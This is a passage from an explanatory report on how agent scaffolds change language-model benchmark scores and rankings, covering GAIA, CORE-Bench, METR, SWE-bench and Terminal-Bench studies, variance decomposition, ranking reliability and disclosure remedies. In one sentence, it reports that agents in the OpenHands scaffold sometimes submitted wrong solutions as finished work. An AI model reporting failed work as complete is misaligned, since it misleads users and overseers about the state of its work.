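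Starace treats 28 as the corrected figure, which assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too optimistic, because the fault occurred in runs long enough for the software to have removed earlier tool calls from the record, and long runs are likely to be more common on hard questions. On Level 1, where ReAct was the best scaffold for Opus, the correction has the opposite effect, and leaving out the lost runs shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3.

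The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had the model operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. On Level 2, models made an average of 22 tool calls per question in ReAct and 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds. The extra calls could come from clicking through web pages as easily as from the lack of a plan. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores in them were within 4 points of each other, or within about 1 point without the lost runs. Nearly all of the 28-point gap is therefore between scaffolds with different tools.

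For two other models, the design of the loop clearly mattered even when the tools were the same. Haiku scored at least 20 points higher when a reviewer checked its answers, while Gemini scored 11 points higher when it planned once and then acted. Haiku may have scored lower with the plan-first loop because it had to plan before looking anything up, and no later step could send it back to revise a poor plan. A tester who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which loop worked better for the other.

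The evidence that the scaffold changes GPT-5.5's score is weak. The largest gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and even three identical scaffolds would usually show a gap of a few points. Starace notes that the confidence interval for the 5.8-point gap excludes zero, but an interval for this measure almost always would. None of the three direct comparisons between scaffolds shows a clear difference for GPT-5.5 on Level 2. Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents, but the test had only 16 of those. No such advantage remained once the lost runs were left out.

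### Large gaps on other benchmarks

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a general scaffold that the benchmark's developers built to compare models on equal terms for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. According to their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code. They checked his results and confirmed a score of 78%.

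Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code had a much smaller effect on other Anthropic models. It raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 4 belongs to an earlier generation and still gained 14 points. They also suggest that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

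The post reports a score of 95% for Opus 4.5, up from 78% under the old grading. The 17-point increase came from accepting correct answers that the grading program had rejected in eight tasks, and from dropping a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The 42% score used the old grading, so the fair comparison for measuring the scaffold's effect is with 78%.

Opus 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite scores of 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite independent tests on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, in which the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

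A more recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Such tasks rely heavily on keeping track of earlier attempts, so better context management could plausibly help a great deal. The two scores aren't enough to tell which feature made the difference, or whether other developers' models would gain as much from similar features.

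### Small gaps on programming tasks

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It had run most of its tests in two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe, and some readers suspected that this understated what the models could do. In February 2026, METR compared those scaffolds with the model developers' own, running Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and OpenAI's Codex.

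METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences were real, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you would expect by chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR tried to test the developers' scaffolds fairly. It read the records of tasks where they had done unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task in case it needed more, but this barely changed the preliminary result. Some failures were clearly the agent's fault. In one task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Opus in Claude Code repeatedly used most of its queries in a script that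 didn't print the results.

The comparison does not rule out a moderate difference. METR thinks extra prompting, for example to discourage giving up early, could improve the developers' scaffolds. It also tested the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex. However, earlier tests with other models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also showed no major improvement.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on three models with publicly available parameters. The models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode), with 50 minutes per task. Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing files, which mini-SWE-agent lacks, and they don't have its 30-second limit on commands. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the number solved out of the 51 hardest.

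| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 / 43 | 96.6 / 44 | 96.4 / 44 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 / 45 | 96.0 / 41 | 97.7 / 45 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 / 29 | 84.1 / 21 | 91.6 / 32 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds is statistically significant. In that comparison, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 6 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. One significant result in six could easily be luck, and a technical fault explains part of the difference. Agents in Pi and OpenCode used one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the grading program used another. This mismatch crashed grading in five of Kimi K3's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode, and those runs counted as failures.

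Inkling's result is much harder to dismiss. It solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, and it also scored almost 6 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi. Dan and colleagues counted only one attempt per task, but a difference that large over 642 tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the same model's score differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so Goose's disadvantage may be large or nonexistent. For four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, the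 paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks than these percentages imply. Those counts would put the largest gap at 10 points.

The scaffolds failed in different ways. With both models, OpenHands sometimes submitted wrong solutions as finished work or ran out of turns. Goose and OpenCode never submitted wrong solutions as finished work, but OpenCode often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with the same success rate can therefore cause different problems for users.

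### What a rerun changes

A model's score can vary even when the test setup stays the same, because the model samples its tokens at random and one different token early in a run can change the result. A gap between two scaffolds' scores is weak evidence that one is better unless it is larger than this random variation.

In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and its score depends on whether a database ends up in the right state. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds supplied with the benchmark. Each combination made one attempt at 15 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, which is only four tasks. Rerunning one combination without changing anything moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks.

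By a rough calculation, luck could easily produce the larger figure, 0.267. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each of 15 tasks, the best and worst scores from four identical scaffolds will differ by about 0.23 on average. The difference would be smaller if some tasks are reliably easy or hard for the model. But 0.267 is the largest of three models' gaps, which makes a high figure more likely. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and present the figures only as estimates.

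Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. Liu and Han repeated at least some of each model's runs with nothing changed and used these reruns as a baseline for comparison.

On the hardest tasks, a rerun typically flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall scores moved much less. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that a scaffold can affect which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score, but Liu and Han's reruns suggest that some of these differences would occur without a new scaffold.

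They also checked whether a scaffold reliably won particular tasks. For two Qwen models, they looked at tasks where two scaffolds had different outcomes in both the first run and the second. The same scaffold won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, one model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

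A single run can also make a difference look more certain than it is. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on the larger set in all three scaffolds. In the first run, its three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

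Eight of the twelve comparisons on the larger set rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds, at 90% confidence. Averaged over the four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though mini-SWE-agent is far simpler. On the larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds, but on the hardest tasks it scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode. Both differences could be due to chance.

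### Tokens and cost

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose: 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen, and 1.55 million against 37,000 with MiniMax. The number of turns was similar, so the difference must come from the tokens counted per turn.

The token counts for Goose look too low, however. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks at 28,000 tokens per solved task, which is about 13,500 per attempted task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. Rereading the instructions and the record on every turn would normally take far more. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out most of this repeated input. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor. OpenCode and OpenHands give more detailed counts, which differ by a factor of only 1.4 for Qwen and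 1.8 for MiniMax.

Other experiments found smaller differences in token use and cost. In tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. In Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode on the hardest tasks. It passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, too small a difference to show that Claude Code improved the score. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

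A scaffold adds to the cost of a run by sending instructions and tool descriptions with every model call. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the record grew with every step.

A scaffold's token use can also affect its score. If a test has a fixed token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens will run out sooner, and the resulting drop in score will look like a drop in ability. METR checked for this with an extra run that allowed four times the tokens.

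### Why the experiments disagree

The kind of task doesn't explain much of the variation by itself, although the small gaps come mostly from programming and the largest from other work. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out differences of more than 2 points between scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

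A better explanation is that some of the scaffolds in the large-gap experiments lacked something the model needed. On GAIA, what was missing may have been a convenient way to search the web. Sometimes it is only a proper connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal adaptation to the benchmark and 73.4% with full adaptation. METR's test, by contrast, compared mature scaffolds, and preliminary results suggested that METR had already paired each model with the better of its own two scaffolds.

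A scaffold can also do the difficult part of a task for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give an extreme example from ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original scaffold, the software retries failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the result. With this scaffold, all seven models tested on one task submitted the same, fully correct data. When the models had to do those jobs themselves, GPT-5 and three Claude models still scored 1.0 out of 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. The scaffold thus changed a model's score by anywhere from 0 to 1.0, depending on whether the model could do the work without help.

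A model's score has less room to vary between scaffolds when it is near 100%. GLM-5.3 failed fewer than 5% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in its worst scaffold, so no other scaffold could have raised its score by 5 points. Inkling's score had more room to vary, and on the 51 hardest tasks it ranged from 41% to 63%, a much wider gap than on the full set. But even on the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3's results differed by at most one task between scaffolds, so its high scores aren't the only reason they agree. Differences between scaffolds are also harder to see when the tasks are too hard. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, no scaffold solved either of the two system-configuration tasks, and none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts at security tasks.

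Limits on how much a model can read or write affect some combinations of model and scaffold much more than others. The clearest loss in Liu and Han's study was for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds on the larger set. In 34 runs, the model reached the maximum response length and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue; 33 of those runs failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs but then prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. This suggests that the limit contributed to the lower score, but the increase could be due to chance.

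A full context window can end a run too. Mini-SWE-agent never shortens its record of the run, and 11 of 45 runs with the same Qwen model overflowed on the hardest tasks. The overflows had a limited effect on its score, because the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks anyway. The effect can be much larger with a smaller window. Liu and Han cite a 2026 experiment by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to a 20,000-token window.

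A model's training may make it depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work in which models tuned on records from one scaffold scored as many as 29 points lower in another. This supports the idea that Opus 4.5 did well on CORE-Bench because it fit well with Claude Code, but METR found no such benefit for the same model on METR's tasks. A model can also fit well with a scaffold that its developer didn't make. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, but its scores with the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

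Many of the experiments are too small to settle the question. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks will detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. A comparison on 50 tasks can therefore show "no significant difference" even when the true gap is large enough to matter to most users, and a 5-point gap on the same tasks may disappear when someone repeats the run. Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun of the same model and scaffold next to every claimed difference, but most comparisons still don't include one.

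## Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

A scaffold can change scores a great deal without changing which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Sonnet led by 22 points in each. A third model, o4-mini, scored nearly 48 points lower. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that model comparisons are unreliable unless testers disclose the scaffold, but only the o4-mini result is relevant to rankings, which can change when models lose different numbers of points.

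### Model, scaffold and interaction

To separate the two kinds of effect, researchers run every model in every scaffold and split each score into parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, use the formula

score = μ + a_M + b_H + c_MH + e

Here μ is the average over the whole grid. The model effect, a_M, is how far model M's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold effect, b_H, is the same for scaffold H. The interaction, c_MH, is how much better or worse M does in H than those two effects predict. The last term, e, is the variation between repeated runs.

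When two models run in the same scaffold, the scaffold effect b_H cancels out of the difference between their scores. The order of the models can therefore change between scaffolds only through luck or through an interaction large enough to outweigh the difference between the model effects. If every cell of the grid has the same number of runs, the variances of the four parts (model, scaffold, interaction and luck) add up to the total variance of the scores, so each part accounts for a share of the total.

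### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the scaffold often explains more of the variation in scores than the model does. To test this, they ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no context compression, no retries after tool failures and no checks on the model's work. The improved scaffold added compression, retries and simpler tool descriptions. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Scores in the table are percentages, averaged over two runs.

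| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, each of which took one pair of models and one pair of scaffolds. Scores also varied more across scaffolds than across models. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5 under the three scaffolds, a variance of 29.56. The variance across scaffolds averaged 18.48 for the three models, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models, 2.37.

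The ratio says little about rankings, however. Wang, Zhao and Ding prove that the interaction is part of both averages:

average variance across scaffolds = scaffold variance + interaction variance

average variance across models = model variance + interaction variance

In this grid, the scaffold variance is 16.67, the interaction variance is 1.81 and the model variance is 0.56. About 88% of the total comes from scaffolds raising or lowering all three models together, which doesn't change their order. That share would be higher if the interaction were zero and the order never reversed. Whether rankings survive depends on the size of the interaction variance relative to the model variance. Here it is about three times as large, though it still includes some luck because each cell averages only two runs.

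The model variance is small mainly because the team chose three models with similar coding scores on a public leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They designed the scaffolds to differ widely, and the minimal one lacks features that most working scaffolds have. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio drops from 7.8 to 3.3. Zhang, Xu and colleagues restrict their claim to similar models and don't present 7.8 as universal. They also admit that they have no independent test of similarity, since the leaderboard scores depend on scaffolds too.

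Six reversals is also weaker evidence than it seems. Across three scaffolds, a pair of models either keeps the same order, which gives no reversals, or changes order in one scaffold, which gives two. Three models make three pairs, so the maximum is six. If the models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each scaffold, all six reversals would occur 47% of the time. Two of the six depend on a single attempt, because in the improved scaffold GPT-5.4 and Kimi both solved 59 tasks in the first run, and Kimi solved one more than GPT-5.4 in the second.

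The two runs never differed by more than one task in any cell of the table, so repeating them would probably change little, but a different set of 100 tasks could change more. If two equally good models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, a gap of 4 or 5 points between them is not unusual, and the largest gap between models in the table is 5. The experiment therefore can't establish which of the three models is best in any scaffold, or that the best model changes with the scaffold. It is good evidence that a fuller scaffold helped, since every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one.

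Another of the paper's examples has a similar problem. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep reportedly raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But a tool that helps every model by almost the same amount can reverse the order of two models only if their scores were already within about a tenth of a point of each other, or if only one of them had the tool.

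### Less similar models

The split looks very different when the models differ more. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage solved out of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
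| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The model accounts for about 88% of the variance in this grid, the scaffold for 2% and the interaction for 10%. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the interaction's share was almost the same, but the scaffold accounted for most of the variance and the model for little. Only 5 of the 60 possible comparisons reverse, and all five involve Claude. Kimi ranks fourth and DeepSeek last under every scaffold.

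Among the top models, the choice of scaffold matters a lot. Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in PI. With one counted run per task, the 8-point lead is only five tasks and could be luck. The 38-point swing between the two scaffolds is much harder to attribute to luck, even though it is the most extreme contrast in the table. PI therefore very probably suits GPT-6 Astra better than it suits Claude, but it is less certain that Claude is really better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands.

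The run records suggest why a scaffold can suit one model better than another. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block a run until the whole task times out. GPT-6 Astra often avoided this by setting its own limit, as it did on 56 to 67% of its shell calls in PI. Kimi repeatedly sent OpenHands an edit command without the required text, and OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. This happened in 48 of Kimi's runs across the study's three benchmarks. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and got its own highest score there on all three benchmarks. A network fault on the provider's side also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues counted these as failures, so some of PI's apparent poor fit with Kimi has little to do with how the model works.

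In other large grids, too, models usually differ more than scaffolds do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers eight models and four scaffolds on many benchmarks, and the range of its model effects is 5.2 times the range of its scaffold effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well models organise scattered information. The models' averages span 27.2 points, while no scaffold moves the average by more than 0.7. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each, and found that the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. These figures depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included, so none is a general estimate of how much the scaffold matters.

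In these experiments too, the ranking of closely matched models is less stable. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models on the same benchmark. In Starace's GAIA experiment, GPT-5.5 came first in the plain ReAct loop, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when the models planned before acting.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most published scores don't come from complete grids of models and scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier results for nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that only two of the benchmarks had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models. To fill the gaps, they built shared software that runs the benchmarks in parallel and records every model call, then carried out 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover programming,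 web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Many have two scaffolds, usually one made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model acts by writing Python code.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to compare how changing the scaffold affects different models. They found roughly as many changes that helped all models, which they call a "rising tide", as changes that helped some and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

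Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, here the rankings of the same models under two scaffolds. It is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (τ + 1)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so 58% of pairs kept their order, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. On the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, the ranking mostly stayed the same. On CORE-Bench, τ between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was negative, so models that did better with one scaffold tended to do worse with the other. That comparison covers only a few, fairly similar models, all from Anthropic.

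Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that the scaffold explains more of the variation than the model does. However, their analysis first removes the variation that price can explain. Stronger models tend to cost more, so this probably understates the model's effect. Many of their comparisons also use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a different baseline could make the specialised scaffolds look better or worse.

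### Why more tasks don't settle it

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues show that adding more tasks often can't help a tester who doubts a ranking. They define reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the differences the tester wants to measure. It is 1 if a repeat with new tasks and scaffolds would always reproduce the ranking, and 0 if the scores vary only because of luck and irrelevant effects.

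When a model scores higher because it fits its scaffold well, that advantage should count for someone choosing a finished product, but it has to be treated as error when comparing the models themselves. On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed systems, each a model with its scaffold, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models inside them.

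For models, the formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_e/(t·s))

V_M is the variance between models. V_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_MS how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, which is the interaction. V_e is the remaining variation, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. The scaffold's general effect doesn't appear, because it moves all models equally. More tasks shrink V_MT/t and V_e/(t·s) but leave V_MS/s as it was. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed

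V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s)

If V_M and V_MS are equal, this limit is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. The table shows this calculation for an invented benchmark where V_M, V_MT and V_MS are all 1 and V_e is 3.29, the value Hardy and colleagues' method uses for the remaining variation.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.48 |
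| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks from 50 to 200 raises the reliability by 0.01, while running each of the original 50 tasks in four scaffolds, which also takes 200 runs, raises it by 0.30.

The real benchmarks behave similarly. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of them. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing and already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

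The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, since each has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two scaffolds. Agreement was 0.15 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58) and highest, at 0.85, on CORE-Bench, where Gundlach and colleagues found a negative τ. The two CORE-Bench results are compatible because Hardy and colleagues included 34 models of very different strength, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Changing the scaffold rarely puts a weak model ahead of a much stronger one, but it can easily reorder a few similar models.

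Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks also makes a ranking more reliable. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 with nine benchmarks and 0.44 with one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had argued that adding benchmarks can't solve the problem, because the effects of undisclosed scaffolds don't average out to zero. This is a good reason to distrust an average score, but a ranking is distorted only by the part of those effects that differs between models, and Hardy and colleagues' projection suggests that much of that part does average out. Their estimates of model strength also agreed better with four outside benchmarks (average τ of 0.79) than a simple average did (0.46), though three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models.

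### Stable rankings of systems

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems more reassuring. It finds that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, even though exact scores become hard to predict. The study uses 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, seven of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

To save money by running fewer tasks, Ndzomga kept only those that between 30 and 70% of earlier systems had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of each benchmark. Ndzomga also compared this method with other ways of choosing tasks. In the hardest test for scaffolds, Ndzomga chose tasks without using any results from one scaffold, then checked whether those tasks ranked that scaffold's systems as the full benchmark did. With the best method for each benchmark, the average τ was 0.80, which means about 90% of pairs of systems were in the same order as on the full benchmark.

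Ndzomga's test changes only the number of tasks and keeps each model in the same scaffold. Its result is consistent with the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for systems, but it does not show whether the models would keep their order in a different scaffold. The ranking on the chosen tasks also matches the full benchmark's ranking partly because the full benchmark includes those tasks.

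Ndzomga also argues that rankings are safer than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. This is true of a scaffold that helps every model equally, but one that helps GPT-6 Astra and hurts Claude can change their order.

### A fixed scaffold, a grid or disclosure

The simplest remedy is to run every model in one fixed scaffold, as SWE-bench does with mini-SWE-agent. This removes the scaffold's general effect from the comparison, but the ranking then holds only for that scaffold. A leaderboard that used PI would put GPT-6 Astra 30 points ahead of Claude, while one that used OpenHands would put Claude ahead. Testing each model in its own developer's scaffold isn't a reliable alternative, because that scaffold may not be the best one for the model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while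 Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Some scaffolds may be more neutral than others. In *When Agents Fail*, OpenCode suited all three models about equally well, though three models are too few to recommend it for every comparison.

Of the three remedies, only a grid of models and scaffolds measures the interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider two models in two scaffolds the smallest valid design, and recommend publishing the variances and the number of reversals. A grid that small is a poor basis for a general claim, because it has only one pair of models and can show at most one reversal. A useful grid needs more scaffolds, and repeated runs to separate the interaction from luck. The total number of runs need not increase if each scaffold gets fewer tasks, but someone has to connect every scaffold to the benchmark, which can take considerable work. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard,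 setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

Disclosing the scaffold takes much less work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for their full scaffold lists a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens and up to three retries. Such a card helps others repeat the test and stops readers from comparing scores as if only the model had changed, but it doesn't correct the ranking. A card for PI would list the missing time limit, but nobody could work out from it how many points each model loses as a result.

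Developers can also label results more precisely. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, found that the same model's score typically varied by 8.6 points across five scaffolds, and it reports each combination of model and scaffold separately. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one file with the result of every system on every task. Such a file would probably improve rankings more than a card, because other researchers could use it to estimate the interaction between model and scaffold, as Gundlach and Hardy and their colleagues did with the leaderboard's data.

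## Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

If better models needed less scaffolding, the choice of scaffold would gradually stop affecting scores and rankings. This has happened to some extent, because reasoning models write out steps that users once had to request in the prompt. But developers keep building new scaffolds, and some problems require more sequential work than a model can do in one short answer.

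### What training has absorbed

Guo and colleagues describe four phases of agent building. Developers worked first on prompts, then on what information the model sees at each step, and then on the whole scaffold, including its checks and error recovery. In the fourth phase, developers train such behaviour into the model. Guo and colleagues expect this to change how much of the work the scaffold does, but not to eliminate the scaffold.

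The best evidence that models need less help comes from programming, where the very simple mini-SWE-agent nearly matched Claude Code on average in Liu and Han's tests. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found something similar on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 69.7% of them in a scaffold with only a shell tool, compared with 71.9% in OpenAI's Codex (a difference of two tasks), 62.9% in Terminus-2 and 47.2% in OpenCode. Stronger models may also depend less on the scaffold outside programming, since GPT-5.5's score varied less across scaffolds than Claude Haiku 4.5's in the GAIA experiment.

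In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tried to move planning from the scaffold into the model. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open programming model, in Claude Code on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They then fine-tuned it on 576 successful runs in which a stronger model, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan and carried it out.

| Model | Who wrote the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nobody | 42.8% |
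| Original | The model itself | 48.2% |
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Nobody | 52.8% |
| Fine-tuned | The model itself | 55.8% |

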